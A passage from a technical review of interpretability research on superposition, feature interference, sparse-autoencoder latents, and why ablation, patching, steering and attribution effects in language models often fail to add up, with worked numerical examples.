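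reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all features except j. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions. Each overlap vⱼ · vᵢ then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The variances of k independent overlaps add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

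Suppose that a separate neuron reads each feature and outputs only the amount by which the reading exceeds 0.5. The readout is open when the reading is above this threshold. The table shows how often interference alone opens the readout of an inactive feature, for d = 1,000 and 10,000 features.

| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Threshold in standard deviations | Inactive readouts that open | Expected number |
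|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.00003% | 0.003 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.3% | 126 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 563 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 16% | 1,547 |

With 10 active features, readouts almost never open by mistake, but with 250, far more open by mistake than there are active features. Interference also closes about 16% of the readouts that should be open, because an active feature's reading is 1 plus interference and can fall below 0.5.

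These percentages depend only on the ratio k/d, so 100 active features in 2,000 dimensions give the same result as 50 in 1,000. The standard Gemma Scope autoencoders have about 100 features active at once, but those features differ in strength and their directions are not random, so the table can't predict error rates for Gemma.

The percentages are based on the approximation that interference is normally distributed. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested a similar approximation in simulations with 2 to 24 active features and up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per combination of settings. Its predictions were close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

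### Why removing an unrelated feature can matter

Features can interfere with each other and still have additive effects. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks made of two linear maps, with fewer dimensions between them than there were classes. They could predict from the overlaps which small changes to an input would make the network choose the wrong class. The predicted changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those found by a standard attack. But each class score in such a network is an exact sum of the input features' contributions. Interactions arise when a nonlinear function, such as the threshold, acts on the sum.

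Suppose features B, C, D and E each overlap by 0.2 with the direction of an unrelated feature whose readout has a threshold of 0.5.

- With only B active, the reading is 0.2 and the output is 0. Removing B changes nothing.
- With B, C and D active, the reading is 0.6 and the output is 0.1. Removing B closes the readout and lowers the output by 0.1.
- With all four active, the reading is 0.8 and the output is 0.3. Removing B lowers the output by 0.2.

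B's ablation effect depends on how many unrelated features are active, even though B's strength, its direction and the network's weights are the same in all three cases. With B, C and D active, removing any one of them lowers the output by 0.1, but removing all three also lowers it by only 0.1, not by 0.3, the sum of the single effects.

The discrepancy can be much larger when many features are active. Suppose an inactive feature has a reading of 0.6 because of 250 small overlaps with active features, none larger than 0.1. Removing any one active feature doesn't bring the reading below the readout's threshold, so the output changes by exactly that feature's overlap. The 250 single effects therefore add up to 0.6, six times the 0.1 effect of removing all the features together. Attribution patching also gives a total of 0.6, because the slope is 1 throughout these single patches.

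A closed readout can instead hide the effect of ablating many features together. If the 250 overlaps add up to 0.4, the gradient is zero and no single ablation of that size opens the readout. The positive overlaps would typically add up to about 3.4 and the negative ones to about −3.0, so ablating every feature with a negative overlap would raise the output from 0 to about 2.9.

At low load, almost all readouts are far from the threshold, so they respond linearly to a small patch or not at all. In the example with 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, removing one feature opens or closes fewer than one in a million inactive readouts. With 250 active features, removing one opens or closes about 1.2%, or roughly 120.

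### Sparsity in models of storage

The calculation uses random directions, but training can arrange a network's features in non-random ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store five features in two dimensions, and it used more superposition as the features became sparser. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, then removed the negative interference within each pair.

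*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through one such pair. One number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Both readouts are correct if only one feature is active, but if both are active, h is 0, so both readouts are 0 when they should be 1.

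In this model, the effect of ablating the second feature on the first readout depends entirely on whether the first feature is active. The ablation raises the first readout from 0 to 1 if both features are active, but leaves it at 0 if the first is inactive. This interaction stays the same size as features become sparser, but it occurs less often. If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². Therefore, when p is below one half, storing both features this way gives less total error than storing one exactly and reporting the other as 0.

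Shi and colleagues place three feature directions 120° apart in two dimensions, so the directions sum to zero. A ReLU readout recovers a single active feature exactly. But when all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is the same as when none are active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) retrained models of this kind with 20 dimensions and up to eight times as many features. With more features per dimension, superposition also dominated at lower levels of sparsity, where more features are active at once. In the first round of training, 82% of features appeared to be in superposition at the highest sparsity in a model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, even though each feature could have had its own dimension. This happened because the networks had not finished training.

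These results complicate the link between load and interference, because a network trained on inputs that often have many active features may avoid superposition and so have little interference even at high load. Interference is a greater risk when a network adapted to sparse inputs receives an unusually dense one. Elhage and colleagues describe this case, in which features are less sparse than the code requires and several combinations of them can account for the same activation.

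### Computing with shared neurons

Networks also compute with the features they store. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of inputs, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The inputs are 0 or 1, and at most s of them are active at once.

1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 per connection.
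2. Subtract 1 from the neuron's total and apply a ReLU, so that it outputs something only if at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To read the AND of two particular inputs, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Two kinds of coincidence cause errors. If at least one member of the pair is active, another active input may connect to the same neuron and add to its output. If neither member is active, two unrelated active inputs may both connect to the neuron and make it fire. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Hänni and colleagues bound the first error by a multiple of s²/√d and the second by a multiple of s³/d, where d is the number of neurons. Doubling s quadruples the first bound and multiplies the second by eight. Keeping the first bound the same would then take about 16 times as many neurons.

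Actual errors should grow more slowly than these worst-case bounds. As long as coincidences are rare, the first error grows on average roughly as s, and the second roughly as s².

Even a perfect version of this layer would produce interactions. With s active inputs, s(s − 1)/2 ANDs are true, and removing any one input makes s − 1 of them false. With 10 active inputs, 45 ANDs are true and each single ablation turns off 9, so the ten single effects add up to 90. If later layers gave each AND the same positive weight, all the pair terms would have the same sign and their sum would grow as s². This non-additivity comes from the computation the layer is meant to perform, so reducing interference wouldn't remove it.

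Errors also accumulate when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers, which use ReLUs to recover a cleaner version of each feature. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch and that the required width grows with the square of the load.

Trained networks don't necessarily find this solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network on the same task with 100 inputs. With 3 inputs active at a time, the network learned a circuit in which every neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on which weight they give each input. Adding the outputs of two groups and subtracting those of the other two gives the AND, plus noise from the other active inputs. The variance of that noise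 grows roughly as s²/d.

The network learned this circuit only when inputs were sparse enough. With about 10 or more active inputs, particularly when the network had no more neurons than inputs, training tended to produce much simpler solutions. One estimated each AND as 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, giving 0.8 when both are active and 0.4 when only one is. This approximates AND poorly, but the inputs' effects add without interacting. Newgas trained a separate network for each number of active inputs, so the result shows how that number affects what a network learns, but not what happens when one trained network receives denser inputs.

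### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers also dispute whether trained networks compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a network that appeared to compute 100 separate ReLUs with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, attribute its apparent success to accidental mixing of the inputs by the network's fixed embedding. This mixing made the task equivalent to learning ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

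When Shi and colleagues set M to zero, the network lost its advantage on sparse inputs and did no better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without the mixing. They note that these results come from single training runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the task free of mixing but trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of its square, which heavily penalises ignoring half the inputs. The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about 1/26 that of the best comparison network without superposition.

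The network represented each input with a pattern of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 patterns. Moving one input's activations onto the neurons of another input with a pattern of the same size switched the strongest output to the second input in every case. The network also made its outputs smaller than the correct values, which limits how much an active input leaks into the outputs for inactive ones.

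Heimersheim co-wrote both papers, and both conclude that the original network did not demonstrate computation in superposition. The later result shows that such computation can arise in training, at least for this task and objective. Only two inputs are active on average. If the patterns were random, a second active input would use about 11% of the first one's neurons. With 20 active inputs, about 89% of an input's neurons would receive a signal from at least one other active input.

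Bhagat and colleagues trained versions of the original network at high load. When each input was active at least 20% of the time, the network gave half the inputs a neuron of their own and approximated the others with a constant offset. It largely stopped sharing neurons between inputs, so a higher load does not always produce more interactions.

### How many active features remain readable

A network also needs to read its features accurately enough to use them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many neurons a layer needs for fixed linear readouts to recover every possible combination of up to k active features, out of m in total, within a given error. A width proportional to k² log m is enough, and a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The width must therefore grow almost as the square of the maximum number of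 active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

Nonlinear decoding can work with far fewer neurons. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) neurons suffice if the decoder can search for the sparsest explanation of the activation. But Garg and colleagues prove that adding only a bias and an activation function to each linear readout doesn't help much, so nearly the same quadratic requirement applies to an ordinary neuron that reads a feature directly.

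The requirement is quadratic because it demands success on every combination of features, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between random directions is about 0.032, so 16 active features with overlaps of the same sign would reach the threshold of 0.5. With random signs, the interference from 16 features is typically about 0.13.

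Vompa requires success only with high probability for any one set of active features, with directions chosen at random. A width proportional to k log m is then sufficient, even for linear readouts. Without additional noise, the exact condition is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. For 10,000 features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 116 dimensions per active feature. A layer with 1,000 dimensions is therefore guaranteed to handle 8 active features, though it may well handle more because the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

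These bounds concern how well features can be read and do not directly limit additivity. A linear network has additive effects even if it mixes its features beyond recovery, and a network that reads two features perfectly can still compute their AND, which makes their effects non-additive. The bounds do indicate when later layers would need nonlinear processing to separate features. Vompa suggests that transformers could decode features through several rounds of correction, which would let them use denser superposition than linear readouts can handle. Removing one feature could then change the model's estimates of several others, and the corrections themselves would produce interactions.

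### Evidence from language models

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of active features in a language model and measured how well patching effects add up or how accurate attribution scores are. The claim that both get worse when many features are active is based on theory and indirect evidence.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how well the effects of individual features predict their joint effect, but its main experiments always use the 16 most active features of a prompt. Zhang and Wang measure errors in attribution patching for patches of different sizes, but they don't separate the effect of patch size from the effect of the number of active features.

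*Instruction Capacity* (2026) varies the number of instructions given to language models and measures how often they make the right word replacements. A drop in accuracy could come from interference between features, but it could also come from attention failures or from instructions that are hard to follow together.

A more demanding prompt may not activate more features. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with more distracting material produced smaller and sparser activations across five models. The number of instructions or distractors is therefore a poor substitute for counting active features.

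Adding detail to a description can also turn off autoencoder latents that were already active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives to a noun and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Some of the noun's original latents became inactive, so "yellow shovel" may not have all the latents for "shovel" plus others for "yellow". This could reflect interactions in the language model, but the autoencoder's threshold could also switch off a latent whose underlying feature is still there.

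The closest evidence on attribution scores comes from a toy model in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), a small network that computes the absolute values of six independent inputs. With superposition, unrelated inputs received paired positive and negative attributions, as if they both supported and opposed the same output. This pattern can also occur without superposition, because some functions, such as exclusive-or, need negative weights.

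A direct test would have to vary how many other features are active while keeping the patched features, their strengths and the total size of the patch the same. Otherwise a larger error might come only from a larger patch, which is already known to worsen gradient estimates. The test would also need inputs where the other features occur naturally, since adding them artificially could create activations the model never produces.

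### Why a high load may do little harm

Interference between random directions should produce interactions of both signs. When two features are removed, the pair term at a readout near its threshold depends on the product of their overlaps with that readout, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The output may also depend positively on some readouts and negatively on others. Random signs are therefore the more natural assumption for this kind of interaction, and the total would grow only as n. A shared sign is more plausible when many features contribute to one quantity that later saturates, or when the network computes many similar ANDs.

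Curvature can fall as more features become active. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the share of inactive readouts close to the threshold rises until about 250 features are active and then falls, because interference spreads the readings over a wider range. With 4,000 active features, a small patch would push only about 40% as many readouts across the threshold as with 250. The readouts would be very inaccurate at that load, but the network's response to small patches would be more nearly linear.

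Normalisation changes the calculation again if a fixed threshold follows it. Vompa notes that rescaling an activation does not change the ratio of signal to interference, but the signal can still fall below the threshold. Suppose normalisation always gives the activation the length it would have with 10 active features. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.1 at any load, while the signal from each active feature shrinks as √(10/k). With 40 active features, the signal falls to the threshold of 0.5. At higher loads, most readouts would stay closed, and removing one more feature would have little effect.

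Features in a trained model probably overlap less harmfully than random ones. According to Shi and colleagues, features that rarely occur together can use opposite directions with little interference, while training may separate those that often occur together. Training may also give related features, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", similar directions, so that they reinforce each other. This would help on familiar combinations but could cause larger errors on unusual ones, such as Christmas in July.

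Language models may also remove some of the interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model responds differently to perturbations along feature directions than along other directions, as error correction would require. The test measures an exponent that equals 2 if the response is a quadratic function of the perturbation. A quadratic function has too few degrees of freedom to favour more directions than there are dimensions, so correcting errors along all the features in superposition requires an exponent above 2. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the tested directions were rotated away from the true feature directions.

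Error correction would make the effects of small patches more additive, because the model would suppress the interference they cause. It could also make the effects of large joint patches less predictable, because the correction has to stop working once errors are large enough. Removing many features together may push the activation past that point even if no single ablation does.

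## Whether the effects of sparse-autoencoder features add up

A sparse autoencoder has a linear decoder, so each active latent adds its own vector to the activation. Removing two latents therefore changes the activation by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. But the effects on the model's output may not add up, because the later layers are nonlinear.

Ma and colleagues measured how far the effects of such removals depart from additivity, mainly in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

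### The SAE Additivity Residual

For each prompt, the measurement works as follows.

1. Choose one layer and one token position, and find the 16 latents with the highest activations there.
2. Keep each of the 16 with probability one half and subtract the vectors of the others. Everything else in the activation stays, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the output measure, such as the logit difference.
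4. Repeat this for 384 random subsets. On 256 of them, fit a model that predicts the output as a constant plus one number for each latent kept.
5. On the other 128 subsets, divide the mean squared error of the predictions by the variance of the output.

The result estimates the first-order SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR₁. A value of 0.05 means that the best sum of single-latent terms explains 95% of the variation in output across subsets. SAR₂ is the share of variation left unexplained when the sum also includes a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents.

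Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions. If each latent stays independently with probability p,

SAR₁ = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (mean interaction of B)² / V

where V is the variance of the output and the sum runs over every group B of at least two latents. A group's interaction is the same alternating sum of outputs as before, up to its sign, averaged over which of the other latents remain. With p at one half, each pair's squared interaction has a weight of 1/16.

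The capped readout min(3, A + B), with A and B each worth 2, shows the calculation for two latents.

| Latents kept | Output | Best first-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| A only | 2 | 1.75 |
| B only | 2 | 1.75 |
| both | 3 | 3.25 |

The interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1, so it contributes 1/16, or 0.0625, to the variance. The total variance is 1.1875, so SAR₁ is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.053. The fitted model gives the same answer, because each of its predictions is off by 0.25, which makes its mean squared error 0.25² = 0.0625.

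### Small residuals, mostly at late layers

Ma and colleagues found a positive median SAR₁ in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Control runs with a linear output gave values around 10⁻¹³, so numerical error is not the cause. A positive value is unsurprising in a nonlinear network, and many of the values were small. In the main comparison of six behaviours in each of the three models, the medians ranged from 1.5% for indirect object identification in Mistral to 8.2% for gendered pronouns in Llama.

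The main comparison used layers 21 to 24, and the residuals were usually much larger at earlier layers. In Mistral, the residual for indirect object identification was 12.7% at layer 8 and 1.5% at layer 24. In GPT-2 small, the residual for copying a name fell from 29.8% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10. In eight of nine comparisons in the main models, the residual was smaller at the latest layer tested than at the earliest, probably in part because less of the network remains after a later layer to combine the latents nonlinearly. But the residual did not always fall steadily. When Llama compared two numbers, it was 32% at layer 8, 6% at layer 21 and 21% at layer 27.

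Ma and colleagues found that adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 main settings. Mean rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the held-out subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms worked less well in every setting, so the gain does not come only from having more parameters. Since the first-order model already ordered the subsets almost correctly, pair terms matter more for exact predictions than for rough rankings. They also reduced the loss from using predictions to choose the subset with the highest output, from 2.7% of the output range to 0.5%.

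The SAR₂ values are less reliable because the pair model has 137 coefficients and only 256 subsets to fit them on. Increasing the number of subsets from 224 to 256 still changed the model's error by about 21%. The estimates therefore probably understate how much of the interaction lies in pairs.

### Comparison with rotated features

To test whether the autoencoder's own directions matter, Ma and colleagues also split the same 16-dimensional part of the activation into 16 different vectors, made by randomly rotating the latents' vectors while keeping their sum the same. The latents had a lower median residual than the rotated vectors in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was large for subject-verb agreement (2.2% against 12.0%) but negligible for number comparison (6.5% against 6.6%).

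The latents may have lower residuals than the rotations for a reason other than independence. Each latent is either fully present or fully absent, so its single term in the fit captures any nonlinearity in the model's response to that latent alone. A rotation mixes the vectors, which turns some of that nonlinearity into interactions. If one latent is much larger than the other 15, the rotations could have higher residuals mainly because of this mixing. The comparison shows that the autoencoder's latents give a simpler description of the model's response, but it doesn't establish that the model processes them independently.

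Accurate reconstruction did not predict additivity either. Across six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, a prompt's reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with how often the first-order model got the direction of a change wrong. For SAR₁, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.43.

### A good fit does not make single ablations add up

SAR₁ compares the output with the best-fitting sum of single-latent terms, not with the sum of single ablations measured in the intact model. Each fitted term averages a latent's effect over states in which about half of the other latents are missing. In the capped example, the fitted term for each latent is 1.5, so the fit correctly predicts a drop of 3 when both are ablated. Ablating each latent alone gives a drop of 1, and the sum of 2 is a third less than the joint effect, even though SAR₁ is only 5%.

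The difference can be far larger with 16 latents. Suppose each has a fitted term of 1, all pair interactions have the same size, and SAR₁ is again 5%. Each interaction is then about 0.17. Removing all 16 latents together lowers the output by 16 whatever the signs of the interactions, but the effects of the single ablations add up to very different totals depending on those signs.

| Pair interactions | Sum of 16 single ablations in the intact model | Joint effect |
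|---|---|---|
| random signs | typically 14 to 18 | 16 |
| all pairs reinforce each other | 36 | 16 |
| all pairs are redundant | −4 | 16 |

In the redundant case, each latent looks slightly harmful on its own, even though the group provides the whole effect. SAR₁ can't distinguish the three cases because it squares the interactions, which discards their signs.

For each held-out subset, Ma and colleagues checked whether the first-order model correctly predicted if the output would rise or fall relative to the intact model. Across the 18 settings, it was wrong for 4.5% to 12.9% of subsets, and adding pair terms reduced this error in every setting. Even a model with a rank fidelity near 0.98 can therefore be noticeably inaccurate about changes from the intact model, the usual baseline for measuring ablation effects.

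### What 16 features can show about high load

Ma and colleagues varied the number of selected latents at one layer of Gemma-3 1B. Increasing the number from 6 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 190.

| Behaviour | SAR₁ with 6 latents | With 12 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| number comparison | 4.6% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| indirect object identification | 5.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| copying a name | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

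If all latents and all pair interactions were equally large, the residual would have risen almost fourfold. It rose by at most a factor of 1.9, probably because the latents enter in order of activation strength and the later ones are weaker.

We can't extrapolate this slow growth to all the latents active on a token. With 100 active latents, the 16 strongest form only 120 of the 4,950 pairs. The other 84 stay active throughout, so the experiment doesn't test how the total number of active latents affects the result. It also leaves out interactions between latents at different token positions, which may arise when later attention layers combine those latents.

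Milder interventions gave more additive results, as the curvature formula predicts. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. When they kept each latent with 75% probability instead of 50%, pair terms still improved the ranking in all nine settings.

### Steering with several features

The effects of features were much further from additive when Ma and colleagues added features to a model instead of removing active ones. They took 16 features that earlier work had published for steering Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each feature belongs to a different layer, from 12 to 30, and has a fixed steering strength. They tested 1,024 combinations and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions.

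The first-order model left 64% of the variance unexplained and had a rank fidelity of 0.587. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the rank fidelity to 0.779. For chemistry, rank fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713, but it fell for four of the 14 subjects, including law (from 0.506 to 0.416).

The larger residual can't be attributed to steering itself, because the steering experiment differs from the earlier ones in several ways that could each reduce additivity. Directions added at early layers change what later layers compute before the next direction is added. Accuracy also depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so a steering direction can steadily change the logits without affecting accuracy until the answer changes.

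### Choosing features by their activations

Researchers often choose which latents to steer or ablate by scoring how well their activations correlate with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine the effect of intervening on one latent, let alone several at once.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, but changing it alone has no effect. Natural prompts can't reveal this because the two coordinates never differ on them. More generally, two networks can give the same outputs on every natural prompt but different outputs when an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it doesn't vary on natural prompts.

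Guo and colleagues compared two ways to predict how the output changes when they set a latent to zero: a linear probe, which fits a straight line from the latent's activity to the output across prompts, and the gradient estimate used in attribution patching. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, counting only ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe does worse than chance partly because it uses only the latent's activity at the final token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only at earlier positions, and the comparison counts that as an error.

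In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although removing it changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

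Gradient estimates also helped with choosing which latents to ablate together. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on new prompts. For every task in every model, sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Scores for individual latents can therefore be used to find a group with a large joint effect, even if the sum of the scores does not predict the size of that effect. The estimates were reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered a latent at five times its highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient estimate by more than half.

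### Massive activations and features that cancel

The effect of ablating a single feature can also reflect how an autoencoder happens to divide up an activation. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These can concentrate most of the variance across activations along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of most models studied.

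A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation's dominant direction from several latents whose components in other directions cancel. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), where the first number is the component in the dominant direction, and two latents contribute (½, 3) and (½, −3), which add up to it. Removing both latents changes the activation by 1 unit, but removing only one changes it by about 3 units, mostly in a direction where the original activation was zero.

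With a linear output measure, the effects of the 3 and the −3 would have opposite signs and cancel when added. Delisle and Tan measured the increase in the model's prediction error, which a change in either direction can raise. They removed the 50 latents with the largest individual effects in Qwen-2.5-7B, first one at a time and then together. They repeated this removing only the part of each latent along the dominant direction, and again removing only the remaining part. The effects are in nats per predicted token, where nats are the unit of the model's loss.

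| Part removed | Sum of 50 single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| everything else | 5.07 | 1.98 |
| whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |

The totals for the whole contributions nearly match because two large errors, shown in the other two rows, offset each other, so the match is not evidence of additivity. Removing one latent mainly disrupts the cancellation, while removing all 50 mainly deletes the dominant direction. The joint runs used a different number format because the original overflowed, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

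These latents also depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A circuit built from the highest-ranked latents could therefore consist mostly of latents that another training run would not reproduce.

Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. For GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when ranking raised the share from 5.5% to 70%. The two Gemma-2 models hardly had the problem.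 These experiments measured which latents recur, not whether the effects of the new latents add up.

### Autoencoders with interaction terms

Another response is to put interactions into the decoder itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but rebuild the activation as

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of latent activations, z ⊗ z contains the products of all pairs, and the last term contains the products of all triples. Each product has its own direction in B or Γ. For example, the decoder could represent "Starbucks" by adding a direction that appears only when the latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active. An ordinary autoencoder would need a separate latent for the company or have to represent it as a mixture of the two words.

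Storing a separate direction for every pair and triple of latents would take far too many parameters, so PolySAE builds these directions from a small shared set. This adds only about 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 small. Across four language models, Koromilas and colleagues found that PolySAE had similar reconstruction error to ordinary autoencoders, and that simple classifiers using its latents performed about 8% better on average. The strength of a learned interaction was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often the two latents occurred together, so the interaction terms do not merely record common word combinations.

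A better description of the activation doesn't make ablation effects additive. Removing either the "star" or the "coffee" latent also removes their product. Adding the two changes counts that product twice, so the effects wouldn't add up even if the network after the autoencoder were linear. PolySAE shows some interactions in the decoder, but later layers can still add others. SAR₁ and SAR₂ could test whether the decoder's pair terms match the interactions in the model's behaviour.

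### How attribution graphs become linear

Attribution graphs avoid interactions by holding parts of the network fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show how features on one prompt lead to the next token. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

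To build a graph, they replace the MLPs with these features and add an error term wherever the replacement is inexact. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values recorded on the prompt, so information passes between features only through linear operations. A connection's strength is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the strengths of the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input before its threshold is applied.

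This sum is exact for the recorded run, but it doesn't show what would happen after an ablation. Suppose an attention head multiplies a value of 4 by an attention weight of 0.5 and outputs 2, and another feature has raised that weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The graph attributes all 2 units to the source of the value and none to the feature that raised the weight. In the real model, removing that feature would lower the output by 1.6, and removing the source would lower it by 2. Removing both would also lower it by 2, which is less than the 3.6 obtained by adding the separate effects.

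The graphs therefore show what information attention moved and where, but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affects the attention weights. Their perturbation experiments on individual graphs also keep attention fixed, so the experiments can't detect such effects.

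Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. When they made the same change in the linearised model and in the original, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the linearised model's predictions of the size of the resulting change became much less accurate than its predictions of the direction. They suspect the fixed normalisation is responsible, since the original model rescales the residual stream after a perturbation and the linearised one does not.

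## Activations the model never produces on its own

Training shapes how a network responds to the internal states that ordinary inputs produce, but does not directly constrain how it responds to other states. Ablation and patching often create such off-distribution states. Sometimes the inserted value is itself unnatural. A head's output may never be close to zero on real text, random noise resembles no real activation, and the average of many activations may resemble none of them. In other cases, as with some resample ablations, the inserted value is natural but never occurs alongside the current state of the rest of the network.

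### Two features of which exactly one is on

Suppose feature A is 1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 0 when it is plural, and feature B is the reverse. The clean prompt has a singular subject, so (A, B) is (1, 0), and the corrupted prompt has a plural subject, so (A, B) is (0, 1). Patching only A from the corrupted run into the clean run gives (0, 0), and patching only B gives (1, 1). No natural prompt produces either of these states. Patching both features gives (0, 1), which the model produces on the corrupted prompt.

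The table shows the output of four networks in these states, measured as the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb. An effect is the drop from the clean output.

| Readout | Clean (1, 0) | Corrupted (0, 1) | A patched (0, 0) | B patched (1, 1) | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A − B − 4 max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
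| A − B + max(0, 1 − A − B) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| min(1, 1 + 2(A − B)) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All four networks behave identically on natural prompts, but the effect of patching B alone ranges from 0 to 5.

In the second network, the patch makes B seem more important than it is by activating a unit that fires only when A and B add up to more than 1, which never happens naturally. That unit may belong to the mechanism for some other task, or its response to this state may never have mattered in training. A later layer could also fail in a state it was never trained on, and the output would then fall for reasons unrelated to the subject of the sentence.

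In the last two networks, patching one feature at a time can fail to show that the feature matters. In the third, a later component adds to the output when neither feature is on, which cancels the effect of patching A and looks like self-repair. In the fourth, the output does not change near the clean state and falls only when B exceeds A, so neither patch has any effect on its own.

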